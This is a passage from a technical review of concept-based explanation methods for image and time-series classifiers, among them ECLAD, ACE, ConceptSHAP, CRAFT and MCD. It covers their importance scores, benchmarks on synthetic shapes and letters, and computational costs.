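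None of the concepts corresponded specifically to large haemorrhages, which doctors also look for. Posada-Moreno and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't use every sign an expert would consider relevant. That may be true, but k-means may also have put the haemorrhages in the same cluster as something else, because ten clusters have to cover everything in the photographs, including healthy tissue and the black border. Running ECLAD again with 20 or 30 concepts would help to distinguish these explanations.

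The other network sorted the metal castings. A single concept with a score of 1.0 covered pinholes, scratches and deformed edges. Well-formed inner edges came second with 0.49, and the background scored 0.00. The well-formed edges are a useful finding because a manufacturer might not have expected the network to use signs of a good part as well as defects.

These results would reassure the manufacturer, but they leave open whether the network encodes the three defects similarly or ten clusters were too few to separate them. Posada-Moreno and colleagues also describe only three of the ten concepts. A manufacturer worried about shiny patches would want to see the other seven, especially any that scored only a little below 0.49.

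### How many layers and how many concepts?

The paper's appendix examines ECLAD's main settings. The published plots come mainly from a DenseNet-121 trained on synthetic images, each containing either the letter A or B among irrelevant symbols. Posada-Moreno and colleagues say the results are also representative of a ResNet-18 and of photographs of leather.

- Single layers gave poor concepts. An early layer produced clusters of textures, colours and edges, and a slightly later one mixed yellow, green and black edges. The deep layers missed symbols such as the plus sign and the asterisk, and their masks spilled over the outlines of the letters, an effect the paper calls a halo.
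- Two or three layers still put the letter A and an irrelevant X in the same concept. Four layers separated most of the shapes, though the B kept a halo that disappeared only when more layers were added. Each extra layer adds to the cost, which is why the paper settles on four.
- With 5 concepts, ECLAD found A and B but merged the X, the plus sign and the asterisk. With 10 it separated them. With 50 it split the B into its centre and its surroundings.
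- The method of interpolation hardly mattered. Nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation gave similar concepts with slightly different borders.

The experiments provide good evidence for combining layers. They also show that a poor choice of the number of concepts affects the importance scores less than the concepts themselves. Even when ECLAD cut the B into pieces, the pieces kept the highest scores, because the scores use averages and half of a letter can have the same average sensitivity as the whole. But this also means a list of 50 concepts may contain many fragments of one pattern near the top, much like the three ocean concepts that ACE returned.

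The user has to choose the number of concepts in advance, and the right number is harder to recognise in real images than in the synthetic ones, where the letters A and B are clearly the concepts to look for. In a retina photograph, two clusters of vessels might be fragments of one concept or two patterns that the network treats differently. Posada-Moreno and colleagues recommend more concepts for tasks with more features, but give no rule for how many.

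### Where the masks blur

A concept sometimes lies next to the object it relates to. In a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish the letter C from the letter O, ECLAD found a concept at the gap on the right of the C, which contains only background. This mask is arguably correct, because the gap is what distinguishes the letters, though someone expecting an outline of the C might take it for an error.

In other cases the displacement comes from the network's structure. The response of a deep layer to a small pinhole can spread well beyond it or shift to one side. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that mask quality depends strongly on the architecture, because some convolutional networks preserve local information better than others. A user who sees a halo around a defect can't easily tell whether the network responds to the surroundings or the activations have merely spread.

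The experiments cover five convolutional architectures. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and lets each patch exchange information with all the others, would be a harder case. A common version has a 14 × 14 grid of patches in every layer, so it has no fine early map to sharpen the masks. A patch's vector can also contain information from the opposite corner of the image. One could still compute LADs, but their position would be a less reliable guide to what they represent.

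### A cheaper score for industrial inspection

*Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* keeps the LADs and the clustering but replaces the importance score. The original score requires a gradient for every class. The new version needs only one gradient per image, because it first reduces the vector $y$ of raw class scores to a single number:

$$q(y) = \lVert y \mathbf{1}^\top - \mathbf{1} y^\top \rVert_2$$

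The matrix inside the norm contains the difference between every pair of class scores. If the scores for "defective" and "good" are 3 and 1, for example, it contains 2, −2 and two zeros. For $n$ classes, $q$ equals $n$ times the standard deviation of the scores (or $\sqrt{2}\,n$ times, if the norm is read as the root of the summed squares). A large $q$ therefore means the network clearly separates the classes for this image.

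The follow-up computes the gradient of $q$ with respect to the pixels and adds up its absolute values inside the concept's mask:

$$r_j(x) = \sum_{p} m_j(p) \left| \frac{\partial q}{\partial x_p} \right|$$

It then averages $r_j$ over the images that contain the concept and divides each average by the largest. The result is essentially a plain gradient saliency map summed by concept. The score no longer compares classes, so snow cannot cancel out as it did in the wolf example, but the score also loses its sign and its link to any particular class.

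The score also changes from an average over pixels to a sum, which favours large concepts. A pinhole of 50 pixels with a gradient of 0.1 per pixel would score 5, while a background of 20,000 pixels with a gradient of 0.001 would score 20 and appear four times as important. Noise makes this worse because the score sums absolute values, so noisy gradients add up instead of cancelling.

The follow-up applies the method to three inspection tasks, each with a DenseNet-121:

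- Glass-fibre textiles, with six classes of 300 images. The five most important of 20 concepts corresponded to punctures, broken threads, missing binding threads, and binding threads spaced 11 or 22 mm apart. The rest scored below 0.01.
- Carbon-fibre textiles, with patches labelled as normal, folded or containing a gap. The top two of ten concepts were folds in different directions, and the third was gaps, with a score of 0.14.
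- Solar panels, with 5,000 images. The top three of ten concepts were missing panels, broken panels and foreign objects. The others scored below 0.04.

The low score for gaps is odd, since gaps define one of the three classes and the network classified every test image correctly. The paper takes the low score as a sign that the network prioritizes folds. But gaps are also much smaller than folds, so summing over pixels may explain at least part of the difference. Comparing the average gradient per pixel would show whether it does.

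The masks were useful for examining the data. The concept for gaps appeared in some carbon-fibre patches labelled "normal", which an expert could then check for labelling errors. In the glass-fibre images, ECLAD marked punctures at the start of broken threads, which agreed with the experts' knowledge that a puncture can cause a thread to break.

Human experts reviewed the textile concepts and confirmed that the concepts matched the features they would look for. This is better than a comparison by the researchers alone, but the experts saw concepts that already had importance scores attached, and it is easy to see a familiar defect in a highlighted region. Neither the inspection tasks nor the earlier work on retinas and castings involved a network known to rely on the wrong feature. These studies show that ECLAD can produce a plausible list of concepts for an apparently sound network, but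 not that it can expose a fault.

### From pixels to time steps

*Concept Extraction for Time Series With ECLAD* (Holzapfel, Posada-Moreno and Trimpe, 2024) adapted the method to sensor recordings and other time series. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) presents the fuller version, ECLAD-ts, which computes one LAD for each time step instead of each pixel. ECLAD-ts also scores each input channel separately, because one channel might record temperature and another pressure, and only one may matter at a given moment.

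One test used recordings of actors who either drew and pointed a prop gun or made the same movements without it. Earlier research had identified two moments that help distinguish these cases. An actor with the gun makes an extra lift of the hand, and an actor without it overshoots when lowering the arm. ECLAD-ts marked both moments in a network with an accuracy of 96.6 per cent. This is a better check than the retina study because the moments were known beforehand, whereas in the retina study the researchers looked for matches afterwards.

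In another test, the network had to detect whether a time series contained a certain shape. ECLAD-ts scored the uninterrupted background highest and the shape lower. Holzapfel and colleagues call this a shortcut, since the network seems to detect any interruption of the background. Such a network might also respond to a shape it has never seen. But ECLAD-ts adds up the gradients over time steps, which favors a long background over a short shape, so the ranking alone is not conclusive evidence of a shortcut.

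ECLAD-ts restores the score's sign, which the industrial version had removed. Holzapfel and colleagues interpret a negative score as meaning that the concept makes the network less sure of its prediction. This interpretation can be wrong, because the gradient describes the effect of raising the input values, not the effect of the concept being present. Suppose a network recognises a fault by a sharp dip in pressure. Raising the values during the dip makes it shallower and the network less sure, so the gradient is negative and the dip gets a negative score, even though it is the evidence for the prediction.

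## Which method recovers concepts planted in the data?

Nobody knows exactly which patterns a network trained on photographs uses, so it was hard to interpret ECLAD's failure to return a concept for large haemorrhages in the retina. Synthetic images make such cases easier to judge because the researchers decide which features determine the label, draw them into the images and record where they are. They can then compare the extracted concepts with the planted ones.

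Knowing what determines the label does not establish what the network has learned, because a network may ignore a planted feature if it can get the right answer without it. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge this and try to reduce the risk by keeping the images simple and balancing the irrelevant features between the classes.

Yeh and colleagues used synthetic images to compare their completeness-aware discovery method with ACE, and Posada-Moreno and colleagues used them to compare ECLAD with both. Each group found that its own method did best.

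### Five shapes out of fifteen

Yeh and colleagues drew images containing up to 15 different shapes, such as a cross. Each shape appeared in about half of the images, independently of the others, with a random colour and position. A network had to predict 15 yes-or-no labels per image, and these labels depended on only five of the shapes. For example, one label was positive if shape 3 was present, another if shape 2 or shape 5 was present, and a third if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present.

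A perfectly accurate network must use all five relevant shapes, because each changes at least one label in some images and none can be inferred from the others. So if the network is accurate, a method that misses one of the five has made an error.

Each method returned five concepts. Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning looked at the ten closest examples of each concept and chose which of the 15 shapes the examples most clearly had in common. Each student judged two methods, so every method had eight judges. The researchers counted how many of the five relevant shapes each student identified, counting repeated shapes once. They tested ACE both with its usual superpixels and with the patches the other methods used.

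| Method | Relevant shapes identified (out of 5) | Answers matching the most common one (out of 5) | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness-aware method | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE on patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE on superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 | Not reported |

ACE did only slightly better than chance, since five different shapes picked at random would include about 1.7 relevant ones on average. The students had little trouble recognising ACE's concepts, because they agreed with one another almost as often as they did for the winning method. The problem was which shapes ACE returned; for example, two of its concepts showed the same shape. One of the k-means concepts was irrelevant to the labels, and one PCA concept showed two shapes in all ten examples.

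The alignment score does not involve people. It measures how well a concept vector $c$ can detect whether an image contains shape $v$:

$$\text{Match}(c, v) = \Pr\left[\, \mathbb{1}\big[\max_p a(p) \cdot c > e\big] = z_v \,\right]$$

Here $a(p)$ is the activation vector at position $p$, $e$ is a constant threshold, and $z_v$ is 1 if the shape is present and 0 otherwise. The score is an average over the five relevant shapes, using the concept that detects each shape best. Guessing gives 0.5 because each shape is in half of the images, so ACE's 0.741 is about halfway between guessing and perfect detection.

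The completeness-aware method had some advantages in this test. It was set to return exactly as many concepts as there were relevant shapes, a number that a user with a real network would not know. It also uses the labels in its search, while PCA and k-means use only the activations. K-means still found 3.75 of the five, which suggests that the network had already discarded much of the information about irrelevant shapes. ACE formed 15 clusters and kept the five with the best TCAV scores, but five of the 15 labels in the data contained an XOR, which TCAV can miss.

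The eight judges of each method also all looked at the same five concepts. Their agreement shows that those concepts were easy to read, but not that another run would find all five shapes again. There is some evidence that the result is stable, since the completeness and alignment scores both stayed above 0.93 when Yeh and colleagues varied the main settings over a moderate range. They did not test whether ConceptSHAP gives the discovered concepts the right importance scores.

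### The ECLAD benchmark

Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested importance scores as well as the concepts themselves, and on many more networks. They created six synthetic datasets, each with two classes of 200 images:

| Dataset | What the network must distinguish | What the dataset tests |
|---|---|---|
| AB | A from B, with an irrelevant plus sign | A simple case |
| ABplus | A from B, among several irrelevant symbols | Clutter |
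| Big-Small | A B 100 pixels high from one 40 pixels high | Size |
| CO | C from O | A feature that matters by its absence |
| colorGB | A blue letter from a green one | Colour |
| isA | A from the letters B to H | Shortcuts |

Some of these tasks are harder for one method than for another. For example, ACE stretches every patch to the same size, which removes much of the difference between a big B and a small one.

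The benchmark also includes two industrial datasets, one of them showing leather, from MVTec-AD, a public collection of photographs for detecting defects. The researchers trained five architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and VGG-16) with 20 random seeds each. All the combinations together make 800 networks, each analysed with three methods. This is a clear improvement on the shapes study, because a result that holds across so many networks is unlikely to be due to one lucky run.

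The benchmark scores a concept by its location, so each method must produce a mask for every image. ECLAD already does this, but Posada-Moreno and colleagues had to adapt the other two. For ACE, they cut the image into segments and tested each segment for the concept. For ConceptSHAP, they enlarged the map of concept scores to the size of the image and applied a threshold. In VGG-16, each position of that map covers 32 × 32 pixels, while the small B is only 40 pixels high. A poor result for ConceptSHAP could therefore come from the conversion to a mask even if the concept is sound.

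### Two measures of correctness

To match concepts with planted features, the benchmark measures the distance between their masks. If $P$ contains the pixels of a planted feature in one image and $C$ the pixels of a concept, then

$$\text{dst}(P, C) = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{q \in C} \lVert p - q \rVert$$

adds up how far each pixel of the feature is from the nearest pixel of the concept. The full distance, DST, adds the same sum in the other direction and averages over all images. Suppose that in a single row of pixels, the feature covers pixels 1 to 3 and the concept pixels 3 to 5. The distances are 2, 1 and 0 in one direction and 0, 1 and 2 in the other, so the total is 6.

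Posada-Moreno and colleagues prefer this to the Jaccard score, which divides the overlap of two masks by their combined area. Two masks that don't overlap have a Jaccard score of zero whether they are 1 pixel apart or 100. This matters for concepts that lie next to a feature, such as the gap in the letter C. The overlap can also increase as the masks move apart. When the researchers shifted a copy of the letter O sideways, the overlap rose again at about 40 pixels, where the left side of one O met the right side of the other.

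Each concept is matched to its nearest planted feature. It counts as aligned if that feature helps to determine the label and the distance is below a threshold, and as unaligned otherwise. Representation correctness (RC) is the average distance of the aligned concepts, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

$$\text{RC} = -\frac{1}{|C_a|} \sum_{j \in C_a} \text{DST}_j$$

where $C_a$ is the set of aligned concepts and $\text{DST}_j$ is the distance from concept $j$ to its nearest feature. The best possible value is 0. Importance correctness (IC) compares the importance scores $I_j$ of the aligned concepts with those of the unaligned concepts, $C_u$:

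$$\text{IC} = \frac{1}{\max_j |I_j|} \left( \frac{1}{|C_a|} \sum_{j \in C_a} |I_j| - \frac{1}{|C_u|} \sum_{j \in C_u} |I_j| \right)$$

It is 1 if all aligned concepts have the maximum importance and all unaligned ones have none.

Neither measure penalises a method for missing a planted feature. A method that outlines the B perfectly but never finds the A still gets the best representation correctness score, 0. Importance correctness can even reward the omission. Suppose a network detects only the B and predicts "A" whenever the B is absent. A method that finds both letters and correctly gives the B an importance of 1 and everything else 0 has an importance correctness of (1 + 0)/2 − 0 = 0.5. A method that misses the A but is otherwise identical scores 1. The benchmark therefore measures how accurate the returned concepts are, while the shapes study counts how many of the planted concepts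 a method recovers.

The distance can also penalize a precise concept. In the CO dataset, only the right-hand stroke distinguishes an O from a C, but the planted feature is the whole letter. A mask that covers only this stroke is therefore far from most of the feature's pixels.

ECLAD's research group has since revised both measures in *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026), which presents a new extraction method for time series. The paper warns that the original scores are sensitive to the alignment threshold. An important concept just inside the threshold raises the first average in the formula for importance correctness, but with a slightly stricter threshold it raises the second average and lowers the score. *CENDRe* uses soft versions of both measures to avoid this. It also replaces the distance with the fraction of a concept's mask that falls inside the planted feature.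 A mask on any part of the O, such as the right-hand stroke, would then score 1, so the new measure is less able to detect an incomplete mask.

### An A, a B and a plus sign

Posada-Moreno and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with one ResNet-34 trained on the AB dataset. Every image has an orange-peel-textured background and a cotton-textured plus sign. Images of one class also contain a cork-textured A, and images of the other class contain a green B. Ideally, the methods should return concepts for the letters and rate at least one of them as important. If they return the plus sign, they should rate its importance close to zero.

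| Method | Found | Missed | Importance scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAD | A, B and the plus sign | None of the three | High for the B and one other letter-related concept, low for the plus sign and background |
| ACE | B and the plus sign | A separate concept for the A | Some high and some low for both relevant and irrelevant concepts |
| ConceptSHAP | B, twice | The A and the plus sign | Low for some letter-related concepts, high for some others |

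ACE also returned several concepts made of random patches of the same background, and another that mixed the A with random patches. Posada-Moreno and colleagues attribute its erratic importance scores partly to TCAV, which doesn't use the size of the derivatives. The benchmark converts a TCAV score $t$ to an importance of $2t - 1$, so a background concept that raises the class score only slightly in every image gets the maximum importance of 1.

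ConceptSHAP's result is easier to defend. Every image contains either an A or a B, so a network can determine the label by detecting only the B. The B alone can then have a completeness score of 1, and a search for a complete set doesn't need to add the A or the plus sign. Posada-Moreno and colleagues regard the missing A as a lost insight, because the network may encode the A even if the search leaves it out. The criticism is fair if the user wants a list of everything the network distinguishes, but not if the user wants just enough concepts to recover the predictions.

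The importance scores are also hard to judge from the masks alone, because in a deep layer a position on the background can contain information about a nearby letter. The importance ConceptSHAP assigns to a concept whose mask lies beside the B may therefore be correct, though the benchmark counts it as an error. One could test this by removing the B from the images and checking whether the concept's score disappears.

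ECLAD's concepts match the planted ones most closely, but they don't show what the network uses either. The A and the B differ in colour and texture as well as shape. If a network responded only to green, ECLAD's mask would still be in the right place, and the benchmark would count the concept as aligned. An engineer might conclude that the network had learned to recognise a letter, and not expect it to fail on a red B.

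### Results across the networks

Posada-Moreno and colleagues present combined results for the AB, CO and leather datasets in charts, without a table of scores. ECLAD and ACE had similar representation correctness, and ConceptSHAP was consistently worse. ACE did well when a feature had a clear outline, like the B or a defect in leather. ECLAD did better on less clearly defined features, such as the A and the right-hand stroke of the O.

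ECLAD's main advantage was in importance correctness. According to the paper's summary, it outperformed the other methods in all experiments, but the detailed results section describes a lead only for most combinations of dataset and architecture. The lead probably reflects a real strength, because ECLAD measures sensitivity at the pixels where the concept is and accounts for the concept's size. But the measure also favors the way ECLAD defines importance. ECLAD subtracts any effect that is the same in both classes, which brings the scores of the plus sign and the background close to zero, as the benchmark requires.

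The settings for the other two methods are more doubtful. For ConceptSHAP, Posada-Moreno and colleagues set the weights of the terms that make concepts coherent and distinct to 0.0000001 and 0.0000002. Yeh and colleagues had used 0.1 for both in their shapes study and 10 for photographs of animals. With weights around a million times smaller than in the shapes study, the terms may have had almost no effect, which could explain why ConceptSHAP returned the B twice. Posada-Moreno and colleagues chose these values after trying others between 0.1 and 0.0000000001, and differences in the software might change the appropriate scale. Still, it is unclear whether the benchmark tested ConceptSHAP with its best settings.

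ACE received only 20 images per class, compared with 50 in its original experiments and up to 200 for ECLAD. Clustering each image's patches takes a lot of computation, which is a practical reason to give ACE fewer images, but a fair comparison would also include a run with equal numbers of images.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to photographs. A letter on a uniform background has a definite outline, and ten concepts are plenty for an image with three or four elements. A street scene contains far more patterns, many of which overlap or have no clear edge. Posada-Moreno and colleagues report that ACE and ConceptSHAP gave uninformative concepts for the retinas and metal castings described earlier. However, they judged this by eye, and they had developed the competing method, ECLAD.

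### What each method costs to run

The three methods differ greatly in how often they have to pass an image through the network. Posada-Moreno and colleagues estimate the cost of each from its main operations. ECLAD needs one pass per image to find the concepts and another for each class to score them, along with one gradient per class. For $N$ images and $K$ classes, the number of passes is

$$(1 + K)\,N$$

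With two classes this is only 3 passes per image, but with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it is 1,001.

ACE needs a separate pass for each of its segments, up to 145 per image, and TCAV adds some more. In the more efficient version that the ECLAD researchers wrote, which stores activations instead of recomputing them, the number of passes is

$$(n_p + 1)\,N + 2 K m b$$

where $n_p$ is the number of segments per image, $m$ the number of concepts per class, and $b$ the number of images in each set used to train a CAV. With 200 images per class, 145 segments, 25 concepts and sets of 40 images, this comes to 156 passes per image, however many classes there are. By this count, ECLAD is cheaper up to about 155 classes.

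Passes through the network are only part of the computation. ACE also runs SLIC three times per image and, with 50 repetitions of TCAV, trains 1,250 linear classifiers for every class. ECLAD multiplies large arrays of activations and gradients, which takes a lot of memory. In VGG-16, the LADs of two images fill more than half a gigabyte, and their gradients fill as much again. Posada-Moreno and colleagues recommend ECLAD for fewer than about 20 classes and ACE for around 1,000, partly because ACE can process the classes in parallel.

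The computation ConceptSHAP needs depends on the number of concepts rather than the number of classes. The benchmark estimates the Shapley values from 100 random samples per concept, so ten concepts require 1,000 samples. Each sample requires retraining the mapping $g$ and measuring the completeness score again. Even if the retraining goes through the validation images only once, each image passes through the network about 3,000 times. Ten concepts have only 1,024 subsets, so computing the Shapley values exactly would have taken about as much retraining as estimating them.

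In the benchmark, ECLAD was the fastest, followed by ConceptSHAP and ACE. The six synthetic datasets all have two classes, which is the best case for ECLAD, so the order could well differ for a network with hundreds of classes.

The follow-up, *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, reports that the original ECLAD needs more evaluations than this, one per image for every combination of concept and class. With ten concepts and two classes, scoring would take 20 evaluations per image instead of 2. The lower figure is achievable because a single gradient for a class covers every pixel of the image, and therefore every concept in it, so a program that handles the concepts one at a time would repeat the same calculation. The follow-up's new importance score reduces the total to two evaluations per image, however many classes there are. This would remove ECLAD's disadvantage on large classification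 tasks, but the benchmark's results for importance correctness apply only to the original score.

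## How do later methods replace clustered patches?

ACE and ECLAD both use k-means, so every patch or pixel belongs to exactly one concept. Most later methods instead describe a patch as a mixture of concepts. For example, a patch that shows a tyre and the asphalt under it might be four parts tyre and two parts asphalt.

### Concepts as a dictionary

Fel and colleagues show that ACE and several of its successors solve versions of the same problem, called dictionary learning. The aim is to find a small set of vectors that one can add up in different amounts to rebuild a much larger set, at least approximately. Put the activations into a matrix $A$, with one row per patch and one column per channel, and look for two smaller matrices:

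$$A \approx UV$$

Each row of $V$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ contains the strengths of the concepts in one patch. The methods all try to make the squared difference between $A$ and $UV$ small. They differ in what they require of the two matrices:

- K-means, which ACE uses, requires each row of $U$ to contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros.
- PCA requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular to one another, and the columns of $U$ too.
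- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires that neither matrix contain a negative number.

Suppose a layer has just two channels, one for tyres and one for asphalt. A patch of tyre has the activations (4, 0), a patch of asphalt (0, 2), and a tyre on asphalt (4, 2). With two concepts, the three methods give these results:

| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Tyre on asphalt, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
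| K-means | (4, 1) | (0, 2) | 1 × concept 1 = (4, 1) |
| PCA | (0.96, 0.29) | (−0.29, 0.96) | 4.41 × concept 1 + 0.76 × concept 2 = (4, 2) |
| NMF | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 4 × concept 1 + 2 × concept 2 = (4, 2) |

K-means groups the mixed patch with the tyre and loses half of its asphalt. PCA rebuilds all three patches exactly, but its concepts are hard to interpret. It describes the plain tyre as 3.83 of concept 1 minus 1.16 of concept 2, and a negative amount of a visual pattern has no clear meaning. NMF finds the tyre and the asphalt as concepts and represents the mixed patch as a combination of both.

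Fel and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and k-means on the last layer before the classifier in three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. In a ResNet50, the relative error of the rebuilt activations was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. PCA always has the lowest error because it constrains the concepts least. But its concepts changed a lot when the researchers extracted them again from other subsets of the images, with an instability of 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. NMF is a sensible compromise on these figures, although an error of 0.57 means that its concepts don't capture a large part of the activations.

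NMF can also have more than one exact solution. If the photographs never show asphalt without a tyre, the only patches are (4, 0) and (4, 2). The concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild them exactly, and so do (1, 0) and (2, 1). The second concept could therefore be "asphalt" or "tyre on asphalt". Mixtures can represent patches that contain two things, but they don't determine how to separate things that always occur together.

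### Factorising the activation maps

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presented ICE as a revision of ACE. ICE passes whole photographs through the network and applies non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to the activation maps, so it needs neither segments nor grey padding. It is "invertible" because the user can turn the concept strengths back into activations and run the rest of the network on them.

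*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* sets out the steps for a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear classifier. With 50 photographs of police vans and 7 × 7 positions, ICE stacks 2,450 activation vectors into $A$ and factorises it. For a new photograph, it keeps $V$ fixed and finds the strengths at each of the 49 positions, which also show where each concept is. The contribution of concept $j$ to the score of class $k$ is

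$$\bar{u}_j \, (w_k \cdot v_j)$$

where $\bar{u}_j$ is the concept's average strength over the positions, $v_j$ its vector and $w_k$ the weights of the class. If "tyre" has an average strength of 0.5 and $w_k \cdot v_j$ is 4, it adds 2 points to the score for "police van".

These contributions and the classifier's bias add up exactly to the head's score for the rebuilt activations. TCAV would be of little use at this layer, because the gradient of a linear head is the same for every image and a concept's TCAV score can therefore only be 0 or 1.

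Zhang and colleagues tried several factorisations and report that NMF did best on computed fidelity measures and in tests with people. *CRAFT* objects that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as separate concepts. That claim is hard to reconcile with the steps above, because all positions share the same concept vectors.

ICE still works on one class at a time, and the user still has to choose the number of concepts. It also shares a weakness with ACE's clustering, since NMF approximates the activations whether or not the head uses them.

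### Crops, sub-concepts and random multipliers

CRAFT cuts up images again, but it uses rectangular crops enlarged to the input size. Many networks are trained on such crops, so a crop should distort the activations less than a superpixel on a grey background does. CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions and then applies NMF. It selects images by the network's predicted class instead of the correct label, so the concepts can also explain the network's mistakes.

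In one of these mistakes, a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT found that the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers. *CRAFT* suggests that people in the training photographs wear such trousers when they clear snow. A saliency map could have marked the astronaut's legs, but it could not have connected them with winter clothing. *CRAFT*'s explanation is plausible, though editing the photograph would test it better.

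CRAFT's full name includes "recursive" because the method can split a concept that makes no sense into sub-concepts. A network gradually merges the images of a class as they approach the output, so a late layer may encode several patterns as one. The user can take the 10 per cent of crops in which the puzzling concept is strongest and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer. People found the resulting sub-concepts only slightly more coherent than the originals. Recursion makes the choice of layer less critical, but someone still has to decide which concepts to split.

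For importance, CRAFT replaces TCAV with the total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies the strength of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score $Y$. The index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the multipliers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the average variance that remains when those multipliers are fixed and only concept $i$ varies. If $Y = 2M_1 + M_2$, the two concepts contribute variances of 4/12 and 1/12, so their indices are 0.8 and 0.2. A concept with twice the effect gets four times the index.

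Sobol indices can detect concepts that matter only in combination, which TCAV missed in the exclusive-or example. For an image with both patterns, the score is $M_1 + M_2 - 2M_1M_2$, and each pattern has a total index of 1. The indices add up to 2, so unlike ConceptSHAP scores, they do not divide a fixed total. They also have no sign, and a concept that counts against the class can therefore rank as high as one that counts for it.

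In a test on more than 100,000 images, *CRAFT* removed concepts from the reconstructed activations in order of importance. The class score fell faster when concepts were ranked by Sobol indices than by TCAV. However, TCAV was a weak baseline if the layer was directly before a linear classifier, because its scores are then all 0 or 1 and most of the ranking is left to chance.

Averaging over positions discards a concept's location, so CRAFT recovers it separately by computing a saliency map for the concept's strength, for instance with Grad-CAM. The strength is the solution to an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula, so CRAFT uses the implicit function theorem to obtain its gradient. Because each map belongs to a concept, it shows what the network detected as well as where, but it can have all the faults of the saliency method that produced it.

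### Do the contributions add up?

ICE and CRAFT represent a concept by a single direction, while *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) uses a subspace, the set of all mixtures of several directions. For example, a tyre seen from the side might activate different channels from one seen from the front, giving two different directions. A plane that contains both directions also covers the views in between. MCD clusters the activation vectors, then uses PCA to find the main directions of each cluster.

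Whatever lies outside all the concept subspaces goes into one more subspace, called the orthogonal complement. As Grobrügge and colleagues explain, this makes the decomposition exact. If $a_j$ is the part of an activation vector $a$ that belongs to concept $j$, $a_\perp$ the part in the complement and $b_k$ the bias, the class score is

$$S_k = b_k + \sum_j w_k \cdot a_j + w_k \cdot a_\perp$$

For example, an activation vector of (3, 2, 1) with class weights of (1, −1, 2) and no bias gives a score of 3. If "tyre" occupies the first two channels, it contributes 3 − 2 = 1 and the complement contributes 2. These contributions add up to the score, but two thirds of it has no concept attached. The guarantee therefore lets the user see how much of the score is unexplained, but it doesn't ensure that the concepts explain much of it.

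MCD also measures completeness for a whole class, by splitting the class's weight vector among the subspaces in the same way. In an example by Grobrügge and colleagues, the concepts have a completeness of 0.66. The calculation uses only the network's own weights, so it doesn't need a trained mapping like ConceptSHAP's, which could learn a shortcut. However, it works only at a layer followed solely by linear operations. MCD's concepts are also hard to tell apart. In the study where participants matched a region to one of ACE's concepts 43 per cent of the time, they did so only 31 per cent of the time with MCD's concepts.

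*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* covers methods that do not rebuild the activations exactly. It compares three errors, each a root mean square over the images:

- The reconstruction error (RE) is the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error (FE) is the difference between the network's output for the original activations and its output for the rebuilt ones.
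- The model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest difference from the network's output that any head could achieve with the concept strengths alone.

If a change in the activations never changes the head's output by more than $L$ times as much, then

$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L \cdot \text{RE}$$

With $L = 2$ and a reconstruction error of 0.3, for instance, the fidelity error is at most 0.6. The left inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and running the original head on them is one way to use the concept strengths. Unlike the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, these errors compare the concepts with the network's outputs instead of the correct labels.

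The paper tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 with k-means, PCA, NMF and two kinds of trained autoencoder. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point, so the bound held but was rather loose. Training a new head on the concept strengths reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent. This is mildly reassuring about completeness scores that rely on a trained mapping, because the mapping had little to gain from a shortcut in this network.

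None of these guarantees ensures that the concepts are meaningful. All three errors would be zero if every channel counted as a concept, even though the user would learn nothing from those concepts.

### Recognisable segments without grey padding

Grobrügge and colleagues wanted to keep MCD's exact sum and make its concepts recognisable. Their method, HU-MCD, returns to ACE's segments but changes how it cuts them out and how the network processes them.

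The segments come from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network trained to outline objects and their parts. HU-MCD runs SAM on 400 images per class and uses its finest division of each image, leaving out segments that cover less than 1 per cent of the image. SAM is much less likely than SLIC to merge a white roof with a pale sky. The average number of segments per image determines the number of clusters, so the user does not have to choose it.

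HU-MCD passes the image and the segment's mask through the network together instead of filling the surroundings with grey. The segment keeps its size and proportions, which ACE's resizing changed. At each layer after the first, HU-MCD discards activations that depend only on pixels outside the mask. The first layer processes the unmasked image, because masking there could erase the outline of a small object such as a tyre. A narrow band of the surroundings therefore influences the result.

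In tests that removed concepts from the images in order of importance, accuracy fell more steeply with HU-MCD's ranking than with ACE's or MCD's. In tests that added concepts to a blank image, HU-MCD's ranking performed about as well as MCD's or better. One of HU-MCD's concepts for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, a shortcut that presumably arose because people hold the frogs in many photographs.

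SAM learned from outlines that people had drawn or checked, so its segments follow human ideas of an object. If a network responds to a faint texture that runs across several objects, no segment will isolate that texture. HU-MCD is more readable than MCD partly because it looks for patterns that people already recognise. It also assigns each segment to the concept with the highest activation, so each segment in its final maps belongs to only one concept, as in ACE.

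### When a good reconstruction changes the prediction

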